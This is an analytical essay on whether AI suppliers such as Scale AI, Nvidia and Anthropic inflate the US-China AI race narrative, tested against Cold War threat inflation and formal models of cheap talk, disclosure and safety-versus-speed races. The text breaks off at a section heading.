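# How AI suppliers shape the story of a national AI race, tested against Cold War threat inflation

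## The claim and how it can be tested

The AI race narrative is the claim that nations are competing for leadership in artificial intelligence (AI), that losing would have grave consequences, and that governments should therefore put winning first. In the United States, the rival is nearly always China. Politicians of both parties make this claim, and so do many of the firms that sell AI or the hardware it runs on. These firms earn more when governments and companies buy more of their products, and critics conclude that they exaggerate for profit. The charge resembles one from the Cold War, when US military services that wanted larger budgets warned of Soviet weapons. Historians can now check those warnings against the weapons the Soviet Union actually had.

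On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the data company Scale AI ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America must win the AI war". The ad linked to a letter, also published on Scale AI's website, from Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive. Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and that China's government spends about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use. He gave no source for either claim. He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The two ratios may measure different things, but readers can't check this without a source.

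Some of Wang's requests were closely related to what Scale sells. Scale pays hundreds of thousands of contractors to label and produce the data other firms use to train their models, Semafor's technology editor reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025). Wang wanted Washington to spend more on AI and to divide the money as large technology companies do: 60% on computing power, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms. He said the government was putting about 90% into algorithms, which would leave about 10% at most for data, so his plan would at least triple data's share of a larger budget. He also wanted every federal agency to have its data ready for AI by 2027. His other requests, for cheap energy, a review of regulations that affect the AI workforce, and federal standards for testing AI, had less to do with Scale's business. He told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal.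 Leadership is the number one goal."

Albergotti thought it was a huge mistake to dismiss the letter as a sales pitch, and some of his reporting supports him. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory, and had long warned that a Chinese lead in AI could make war more likely. The letter could promote his business and still be sincere and correct.

### Who the suppliers are

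Suppliers come in two kinds. Compute sellers supply AI chips, or the data centres and cloud services that run them. Nvidia designs the chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy them in bulk and rent out computing time to AI developers, other companies and governments. Model sellers supply AI models or systems built on them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to consumers, businesses and public agencies, and Palantir's customers include armed forces. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so more spending on AI helps it less directly. Some firms belong to both groups, and the groups own parts of each other. Microsoft, for example, has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Scale sells data, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group, but its income also rises with spending on AI. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, according to the investors' site Contrary Research, and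 Wang left to run Meta's AI work.

The US government is a customer of these firms as well as their regulator. Transformer counts up to $10 billion in Defense Department contracts for Palantir and a $249 million deal for Scale in 2022. (Transformer's own position deserves a note. Its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, as the article discloses.)

Suppliers who agree about the race can want opposite policies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that "America must win the global AI competition" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He argued that this works best when the world's AI runs on American technology, which supports selling it widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees the same rivalry but asks for tighter limits on the chips that China can buy.

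### Five questions

The complaint that suppliers "sell" the race contains five separate questions:

1. Do suppliers gain from the race narrative?
2. Do they spread it?
3. Is it exaggerated?
4. Do governments act on it because suppliers say it?
5. Does safety lose as a result?

A yes to one question on the list doesn't answer the next, but people who make the complaint often answer the first two and treat the rest as settled.

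A firm can gain from a story that others tell. In the autumn of 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Senator Ted Cruz was warning about ceding AI leadership to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. Fear of China can bring a chip company government orders, but it can also bring rules that close its Chinese market, so gains and losses have to be worked out for each firm and each policy.

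Firms can also spread a story that is true. The day before Wang's advertisement ran, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model strong enough to set off fresh calls in Washington for deregulation, so his statement that the gap was shrinking had some basis. But the race narrative has several parts, including how close China is, whether it is trying to reach the same goal, and how bad it would be to come second, and a supplier could be right about one and wrong about another. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications and found critics who call the Chinese threat exaggerated. Some of these critics cite a count of notable models, 61 American against 15 Chinese, and He and Heeks add a 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI that ranked the United States first and China 23rd. These figures measure breadth and are little help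 in estimating how many months separate the best model in each country, which is what Wang's claim was about. Transformer challenges a different part of the story, pointing out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy never mentions artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that many Americans take to be the goal of the race.

Even if the story is exaggerated, officials may ignore it or believe it for reasons of their own. In July 2025, the day after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, the White House released *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of praise from the industry. This praise shows that the firms liked the plan, but not that they caused it. Shared careers also make influence harder to trace. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's top AI appointees, is a former managing director at Scale, and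 someone with that background may hold Wang's views without needing to hear them from Wang.

A similar difficulty arises in Congress, where Roll Call describes Republicans invoking the race to argue for lighter regulation and more coal power, while Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, invokes it to argue for tighter limits on chip sales. If the same premise is used to support opposite bills, it may have little influence on either. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that politicians use the narrative "to unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. Good evidence of supplier influence would be a decision that officials changed after a supplier pressed them, even though their other information weighed against the change.

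A government can respond to the race without weakening safety measures. Restricting a rival's access to chips does not remove any safety tests at home, and Wang's own letter asked for federal testing standards. Officials may also drop a safety rule that they would have dropped anyway. The charge against suppliers therefore depends on whether the race narrative changed the outcome of a safety-versus-speed trade-off, meaning a choice between testing, oversight or delay and faster development or release.

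### Threat inflation, honest error and profitable truth

Foreign policy scholars call this kind of exaggeration threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They admit that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find the definition imperfect. One problem is that "attempt" seems to require proof of intent. Another is that a disinterested analysis may not exist.

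*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) offers a test that is easier to apply. It examines the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 and lists four marks, any one of which distinguishes threat inflation from ordinary caution. The right-hand column below gives an invented AI example of each.

| Kaufmann's mark | Iraq, 2002–03 | What it could look like in AI |
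|---|---|---|
| Claims outside the range that disinterested experts find plausible | Saddam Hussein was beyond deterrence, though few experts doubted that the United States had deterred him since 1991 | A figure for China's computing power far above every independent estimate |
| Worst-case claims on many matters that have little to do with one another | Nuclear progress, germ weapons and ties to al-Qaeda, all at their most alarming | China leads in models, military adoption, talent and public support |
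| Double standards for evidence | Officials publicised intelligence that helped their case and suppressed the rest | Trusting a Chinese laboratory's results when they impress and doubting them when they don't |
| Circular reasoning | Hostile intentions proved the weapons, and the weapons proved the intentions | China must have a secret project because it seeks dominance, which the secret project proves |

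The second mark is weaker evidence for AI than it was for Iraq. Chips, electricity, money and models depend on each other, so a country gaining in one may well be gaining in the others, and an honest analyst could report bad news on all four.

Honest error is different from threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer describe realists as holding that governments normally overestimate threats because they can never be sure what a rival intends, have limited intelligence, and have a duty to prepare for the worst. On this view, much of what looks like inflation only looks that way in hindsight. The objection has force, so a fair test must compare a speaker's claims with the evidence available at the time. Later evidence alone cannot show that the speaker inflated the threat.

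It is more useful to define threat inflation by the claim than by the sincerity of the person making it. It means presenting a danger as larger or nearer than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. Sincere people can do this as well as liars, because of what psychologists surveyed by Thrall and Cramer call "motivated" biases, which let people whose conduct looks self-serving believe in good faith that they are serving the country. Someone who reads thin evidence fairly and turns out to be wrong has not inflated the threat.

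The remaining case is a person who profits from a warning and is right. An interested informant is anyone who supplies information to a decision-maker and gains from one of the possible decisions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to advanced AI, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund, which Transformer puts at over $1.5 billion, to invest mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a financial interest in people believing the essay, but someone who sincerely believed it would also invest this way. An interest of this kind is a good reason to look for a second source, but it isn't evidence of whether that source will confirm the warning.

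Officials with nothing to sell may also inflate threats. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes this partly to the way American government spreads power among so many committees, agencies and interest groups that almost any change meets resistance. Warning of danger helps officials overcome that resistance. An exaggerated speech about China is therefore weak evidence that a supplier influenced it.

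### Chip controls, the Action Plan and Cold War estimates

Export controls are government rules on which chips and chip-making tools firms may sell or rent to which foreign buyers. American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses rest on a 2018 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them. The bureau keeps a list of controlled items, and a firm that wants to send one to a restricted destination applies for a licence. A "presumption of denial" is close to a ban, while under case-by-case review officials may approve the licence. Foreign-made goods fall under the same rules if they contain more than a small share of American content.

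Since October 2022 the bureau has intermittently widened the controls on AI chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The aim is to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. In 2026 the administration both loosened and tightened the controls. In January it allowed case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, then the company's second-best AI chip, with a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way. In November it began requiring licences for chips bound for any data centre in the world that rents out significant computing power to Chinese companies. Controls like these take a market away from compute sellers, but they also hold back the Chinese competitors of American model sellers, which partly explains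 why Huang and Amodei disagree.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* is the clearest official statement of the race narrative. It opens by placing the country in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and its full introduction calls winning "imperative". It then sets out three groups of policies: faster innovation, mostly through less regulation and more government use of AI; more data centres and power plants; and exports of American AI to allies, combined with stricter enforcement of chip controls against rivals. The plan's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), also includes money for research into how models work and how to control them, and support for testing them.

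The plan's definition of victory matters as much as its tone. The plan states that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards, and David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, described winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. By that definition, a sale abroad by an American supplier is a step towards winning. Suppliers therefore hardly need to exaggerate for the national goal to coincide with their own, and the question becomes whether that goal is sensible.

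During the Cold War, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead between the Soviet Union and the United States in about half an hour. Bombers took hours and defenders could try to shoot them down, but there was no working defence against an ICBM. After the Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957, American officials had to judge how many it would deploy and how soon. The belief that the Soviet Union would pull far ahead was called the missile gap.

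Their most authoritative guide was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies. In the 1950s and 1960s, a central CIA staff drafted each estimate from material the agencies supplied, agency representatives argued over the wording, and the agency heads met to approve it. An agency that still disagreed could add a footnote under its own name giving the judgement it preferred. The intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force took part, and each service's budget could rise or fall with the estimate. The footnotes therefore record what informants with a stake in the estimate said, alongside what their colleagues believed on the same day from much the same evidence. Policymakers do not have to accept an estimate. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, as Kaufmann notes, the agencies judged Hussein unlikely to make an unprovoked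 attack on the United States with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the administration argued the opposite.

The United States had no such standing comparison of its own AI with its rivals' when the Action Plan appeared. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan from the think tank CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri called this "a major gap" and said that intelligence agencies look abroad, the Commerce Department looks at home, and they seldom combine what they find. Under the plan, defence and intelligence officials were to compare how far each country's security services have adopted AI, and agencies were to gather more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Until someone combines the foreign and domestic findings, officials who want to know how close China is have good reason to ask the AI firms.

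## Formal models of a buyer who learns about a threat from the seller

A government that asks AI suppliers how close China is has the same problem as any buyer who learns from the seller how much to buy. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists mostly study this problem with two kinds of model. In models of cheap talk, the seller can claim anything without penalty and the buyer can't check it. In models of verifiable disclosure, the seller can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A warning about China based on confidential knowledge is close to cheap talk, while one based on a test outsiders can repeat is closer to disclosure. In both kinds of model, a seller can have a stake in the answer without misleading the buyer on average.

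### A seller who wants a somewhat larger response

Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Here the sender is the seller of weapons or computing power, the receiver is a government buyer, and the action is the size of the buyer's response.

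*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the textbook version. The threat, θ, lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the seller knows θ. The buyer chooses a response, a, and suffers a loss of (a − θ)², so the buyer's ideal response is θ. The seller's loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is the seller's bias, so the seller's ideal response is θ + b. Both sides know b. If b is 0.1 and the scale stands for spending of up to $100 billion, a seller facing a threat that calls for $40 billion would want the buyer to spend $50 billion. The seller's interest in higher spending is limited, since it would dislike $60 billion as much as $40 billion.

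The buyer can't rely on exact reports. If the buyer believed them, a seller who saw a threat of 0.4 would report 0.5. A buyer who expected this would subtract 0.1 from every report, and the seller would then add another 0.1 to make up for it.

Vaguer messages can work. Let the seller say only "low" or "high", with a cutoff t between them. A buyer who hears "low" knows that θ is somewhere between 0 and t, and responds with the midpoint, t/2. After "high", the midpoint is (1 + t)/2. A seller who sees a threat of exactly t must have no preference between the two messages, or sellers just to one side of the cutoff would switch. That seller's ideal response, t + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the buyer's two responses:

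t + 0.1 = (2t + 1)/4, so t = 0.3.

The seller says "low" for threats below 0.3, and the buyer responds with 0.15. For threats above 0.3 the seller says "high", and the buyer responds with 0.65. There is no room for a third message. The same reasoning with more cutoffs makes each interval 4b, or 0.4, wider than the one below it, so three intervals would need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1. With a bias of 0.01, seven messages would fit. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the buyer learns nothing at all. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form for a much wider class of preferences. (Their proof contained some mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in a corrigendum, but the theorem was correct.)

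The average response is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which is exactly the average threat. A buyer who knows the bias therefore makes no error on average, but loses detail. The buyer responds at 0.65 to a threat of 0.31, about twice what it warrants, and also to a threat of 0.95, about two-thirds of what it warrants. A single overestimate is poor evidence that a seller has fooled a buyer, because wary buyers overestimate too. A long run of errors in the same direction is better evidence. Statements against the seller's interest carry more information, since "low" narrows the threat to three-tenths of the scale and "high" only to seven-tenths.

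The seller is also worse off because of its bias. Its average loss is about 0.041, but would be only 0.01 if it could commit to reporting θ truthfully. A seller like this one therefore has a reason to welcome outside checks on its claims.

Every cheap talk model also has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every message and the seller has no reason to make any of them informative. An official who dismisses all suppliers as salesmen could help bring this about, leaving both sides worse off.

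If the seller wants as much spending as possible whatever the threat, babbling is the only outcome in this model, because the seller would always send whichever message produced the largest budget. The buyer can still believe such a seller about where to spend. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller offers two goods, earns the same from either, and tells the buyer which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. This result depends on the seller not caring which good the buyer picks, and Wolitzky doubts that it holds if the seller cares even slightly. AI suppliers do care, as Scale AI's request for more federal spending on data shows.

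### When the stake does inflate the response

Now suppose the buyer is naive and takes the seller's figure as the truth. The seller reports θ + 0.1, the buyer acts on it, and the response is 0.1 too high. When θ is above 0.9, the error is smaller because the seller can't report more than 1.

In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) study a seller who can't tell whether a buyer is naive, which happens with probability α, or wary. If the scale has no upper limit, the seller reports θ + b/α, where θ is the true threat and b is the seller's bias. With a bias of 0.1 and half of buyers naive, the seller adds 0.2. Wary buyers subtract 0.2 and respond correctly, while naive buyers overshoot by 0.2. The seller doesn't exaggerate further because naive buyers would then overshoot even the seller's own ideal by too much. If only one buyer in ten is naive, the seller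 adds 1.0. The average overshoot across all buyers is 0.1 in both cases. Because claims become more inflated as the share of naive buyers falls, extravagant language about a race is compatible with most officials reading it correctly.

When the scale has a top, like the one from 0 to 1, the seller has less room to exaggerate and has to use the same few alarming messages for many different serious threats. Ottaviani and Squintani find that teaching naive buyers to be wary can make this worse, because the seller exaggerates more and reaches the top sooner. Reducing the seller's bias does not cause this problem.

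A buyer who doesn't take the seller's words at face value can still misjudge the seller's stake. Suppose the buyer wrongly thinks the seller is neutral, takes "high" to mean above 0.5, and responds to "low" with 0.25 and to "high" with 0.75. A seller with a bias of 0.1 will say "high" whenever the threat is above 0.4. The correct responses are then 0.2 and 0.7, so the buyer's response is 0.05 too high after either message. Uncertainty about the bias is a smaller problem than underestimating it. Ottaviani and Squintani describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the sender may or may not be biased, and a rational receiver who knows this makes no error on average, though such a buyer will trust some biased sellers too much and some honest ones too little.

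The race narrative relies on arguments as much as numbers, and the same logic applies to both. *Strategic communication of narratives* (2024) models a politician who arranges arguments to win votes, and predicts that rational voters will correct for the politician's interest in winning.

*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) shows that requiring suppliers to declare what they stand to gain can backfire. In the model, a seller earns more on some goods than on others, and releases information partly to steer buyers towards the more profitable ones. If buyers can see the profit on each good, steering stops working, and the seller may decide to release less information.

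Secrecy alone doesn't inflate the response. The buyer in the worked example can't check the seller's claims but is still right on average, because that buyer knows the seller's bias accurately. The obvious way to learn the bias is to compare past warnings with what later happened. If the evidence stays secret for years, a buyer who underestimates the bias can keep overshooting all that time.

Checkable evidence can mislead too, if the seller can choose how precise to be. In the *Spin Doctors* experiment, senders could disclose any range that contained the true value. They tended to rule out values below the true one and stay vague about those above it, which systematically misled some receivers. A supplier that knows China is six months behind might say it is "at most six months behind", which is true but sounds more alarming.

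A large response can also suit the buyer. Officials may want bigger budgets for their agencies, or find that alarm helps them pass bills. If an official's ideal response is also θ + 0.1, the seller has no reason to exaggerate to that official. The seller reports θ exactly, the official chooses θ + 0.1, and taxpayers pay for an overshoot as large as the naive buyer's, even though neither the seller nor the official has deceived anyone. If the official then has to persuade a legislature, the official becomes the biased sender, and the same problem arises between the official and the legislature.

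### Rival sellers and the premise they share

Governments usually hear from several interested informants, and many people expect competition between them to bring out the truth. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts 1985, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986) tests this idea for claims that the buyer can verify.

They found that competition may be unnecessary if the buyer is sophisticated and well informed. Suppose the seller now wants the largest possible response, and everyone knows that it has a study that measures the threat exactly. The seller will certainly publish a result of 1, so a buyer who sees no study concludes that the threat is lower. That gives a seller with a result of 0.9 a reason to publish, then a seller with 0.8, and so on until the buyer takes silence to mean a threat of zero. The argument fails if the buyer doesn't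 know that the study exists or what the seller wants.

Suppose a buyer reads nothing into silence and responds with 0.5 unless someone produces evidence. The seller publishes every result above 0.5 and hides the rest. The response averages 0.75 half the time and is 0.5 the other half, so it averages 0.625 overall, while the average threat is only 0.5. If a rival has the same study and wants the smallest possible response, the rival publishes everything the seller hides, and even this unsophisticated buyer responds correctly every time. According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, this requires that for every possible truth, some sender wants it known.

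If the rival also wants a large response, it hides the same results as the seller and the average stays at 0.625, as it would with ten such rivals. Competition is therefore a weak check on a premise that all the competitors share. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about selling chips to China, and each has a reason to expose bad evidence from the other on that question. If both gain when the government believes that the race is close, neither has a reason to publish evidence that it isn't. Officials who watch them argue may treat the one point that nobody disputes as the best established, though competition has tested it least. Similarly, the American armed services could dispute each other's missile counts while all gaining from the belief that the Soviet Union was dangerous.

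Models of cheap talk lead to much the same conclusion. *A model of expertise* (2001) describes a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Hearing both is never better than hearing one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, and a chance for rebuttal can then bring out the whole truth. Wolitzky describes how the decision-maker can get the truth even from experts biased in the same direction, by asking them separately and choosing something both hate if their answers differ. That might work on two suppliers who never speak to each other, but suppliers who share an interest would gain by agreeing beforehand on a higher estimate of the threat.

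A wary buyer can still learn from what all the suppliers leave out. If any of them could easily show that China was close and none does, China probably isn't close. This inference is weaker if the suppliers may have no evidence, as in the model in Kartik, Lee and Suen's *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026). If the threat is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and a single seller has a study half the time, the seller hides any result below about 0.41, and a buyer who is shown no study estimates the threat at about 0.41.

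Kartik and colleagues also find that the value of extra senders depends on whether it costs more to disclose evidence or to conceal it. Disclosure is costly when evidence contains trade secrets, as an AI supplier's evidence about its own models or customers might. Each sender then discloses less when there are others, and adding one can leave the decision-maker worse off even if the senders have opposing interests. When concealment costs more, each sender discloses more when there are others, and an extra sender always helps the decision-maker. Their example of a concealment cost is the $70 million that American regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of deaths and injuries. A government with few neutral sources might therefore gain more from penalising suppliers who hide evidence than from inviting more suppliers to testify.

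### From the models to real governments

Models like these can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Even if suppliers profit from fear of China, concluding that the government overestimates China requires at least one further premise, such as that officials underestimate the suppliers' stake or want a large threat themselves. The models can't show which of these is true of Washington, how biased any supplier is, or how close China is. They also assume the seller knows the size of the threat, but an American AI firm may be guessing about Chinese laboratories much as officials are.

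People in laboratory experiments don't behave quite as models with fully rational players predict. Ottaviani and Squintani report that senders in cheap-talk experiments inflate their claims and deceive some receivers, yet pass on more information than the theory predicts. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) ran experiments in which competing experts advised jurors, and competition produced more truth-telling than game theory predicted. Real officials may therefore be easier to fool than the wary buyer in the models, yet still learn more from suppliers.

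A sincere supplier is easier to correct for than a calculating one. If it overestimates every threat by 0.1 and reports its estimate, a naive buyer still overshoots by 0.1. But a buyer who knows about the error can subtract 0.1 and recover the true threat level, because a sincere supplier doesn't respond by adding more.

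## Formal models of how a race affects spending on safety

A company or government that overestimates a rival may overspend and may also cut testing and other precautions to go faster. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this choice, usually assuming that being first brings a prize, that precautions slow a racer down, and that a careless racer can cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

### Giving up safety for speed

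Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If it is 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

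A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety becomes slightly more likely to win. Against that, it runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by enmity times the number of teams (or 1, if the result is higher). Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

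| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. For instance, if the teams know everyone's capability, a larger field makes it more likely that the runner-up is close behind the leader. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

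In the model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk of disaster. When two teams know each other's capability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own.

### What an exaggerated rival does to the leader

Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous when the rival is close, because the leader then cuts safety to stay ahead. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, the leader might have a capability of 0.6. If it believes its rival's capability is 0.5, it must allow for the rival dropping all its precautions and scoring 0.5. The leader can then have a safety level of only 0.1 if it is to stay ahead. If it believes the rival's capability is 0.2, it can have a safety level of 0.4.

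Now suppose the true value is 0.2, but an informant with something to gain persuades the leader that it is 0.5. The leader cuts its safety from 0.4 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%, though the rival has done nothing new.

Exaggeration can do more damage between milder rivals. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, because a rival that is less bothered by losing takes fewer risks to win. With an enmity of 0.5, the same exaggeration cuts the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%.

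Underestimating a rival is also risky, because the leader can lose the race. If the rival stands at 0.5 but the leader believes it stands at 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and scores 0.2. A rival that knows this can win with any safety level below 0.3. If it chooses a level just below 0.3, the chance of disaster is a little over 70%, which is lower than the 90% that results when the leader's estimate is accurate. People who warn about China have this case in mind, and a leader with an enmity of 1 would regard losing as no better than a disaster.

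These results rest on two strong assumptions, that the tiniest advantage guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager relax both in an early draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022). When luck also matters, so that the team with the better score merely has a better chance of winning, cutting corners helps less and teams are generally more careful. Revealing capabilities still makes evenly matched teams less careful, but it makes teams that are far apart more careful. Unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory, the second effect is often larger, and the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. If losers can also cause disasters, the overall risk rises, partly because each team relies on the others' precautions.

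The effect of exaggerating a rival's progress also depends on how far ahead or behind the rival then appears to the listener. Emery and colleagues note that a team that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up, which lowers the risk, so the claim most likely to reduce safety is that the race is close.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in this position. The experiment paired 338 participants in a game of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those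 facing 60%, but found no difference. An exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The players saw their true positions, so the experiment doesn't test exaggeration directly.

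### The price of computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens to safety when computing power becomes cheaper or dearer. Their model is built around the "safety tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe compared with an equally capable system that isn't. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

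performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ

Here "safety" means the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with more compute. θ sets the size of the safety tax. When θ is high, each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe.

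Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and cheaper chips lead every developer to double its compute for both safety and performance. Performance rises by 41%. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%, so a 50% chance of avoiding one drops to 41%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19% and the chance increases from 50% to 54%. The odds stay the same when θ is 1. In general, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes identical developers safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if it is smaller. They have little evidence on which case applies to AI. They cite one study in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, which suggests that cheaper compute could sometimes improve safety.

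Giving cheap compute to just one developer has more complicated effects. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, because it can set off more racing than it pays for in safety. A subsidy large enough to put the others out of contention makes disaster very unlikely, since the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend on safety. Even helping the more careful developer can backfire. If it is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the rival may respond by cutting corners, and the gain in one place may not make up for the loss in the other. (Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer at many settings instead of proving them, and their developers can't enter or leave the race.)

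Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that extra resources can raise or lower risk, depending on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. With few firms, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, extra resources can allow both safety and speed. With many firms, each may keep racing even when it expects advanced AI to do it more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt it anyway, so it might as well try to win.

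A compute seller that supplies every racer earns the same from a chip whether the buyer uses it for safety or for performance. It therefore has no direct reason to oppose safety work, and a rule that required more safety computing could increase its sales. Its income depends on the racers' total spending on compute, which depends on how close they think they are. A simplified version of the model of Jensen and colleagues leaves out safety and disaster and makes performance proportional to compute. In this version, two developers who believe they are equally good each spend a quarter of the prize's value on compute, so the seller collects half of it. If they believe that one of them gets four times as much performance from each chip, each spends 16%, and the seller collects 32%. The belief that the race is close therefore raises the seller's income, and in Armstrong's model it also leads the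 leader to cut safety.

A dominant seller can partly offset this by charging high prices. If θ is above the dividing line, the seller's pursuit of profit slows performance more than it harms safety. But Jensen and colleagues assume that whoever influences the price, such as a government using industrial policy, wants to make the race safer, which is not a seller's aim.

### A lead as time for safety

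These models also support an argument in favour of racing. In Armstrong's model, the leader is safer with a lead of 0.4 than with one of 0.1, and in the compute model the safest outcome is one developer with an overwhelming advantage. On this view, a country that wants safe AI should first get well ahead, perhaps by denying chips to its rival, and then use the lead to be careful.

The argument depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety. In both models it does so because developers value only winning, so a leader sure of victory gains nothing from more speed. Jensen and colleagues warn that their result doesn't strictly hold if developers value better AI for its own sake. Real developers do, since a better model brings in more customers even when no rival is close. The size of the lead also matters, because making chips more expensive for one side resembles subsidizing the other,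 and a moderate subsidy may make the race more dangerous.

The leader must also believe it is ahead before it will use its lead for safety. A supplier may tell officials that a lead would give them time for safety and also that China is about to catch up. Officials who accept both claims will feel that it is still too risky to use that time.

A lead of a few months could still be valuable if AI begins to speed up AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering, the work of building AI systems, to surpassing top scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed, with half of the progress and three-quarters of the danger coming in the last three months. Knowledge from safety research accumulates and lowers the danger at every later stage. Three extra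 months of this research before the last three would lower the danger in those final months by about 23%.

### Beliefs about whether the rival will slow down

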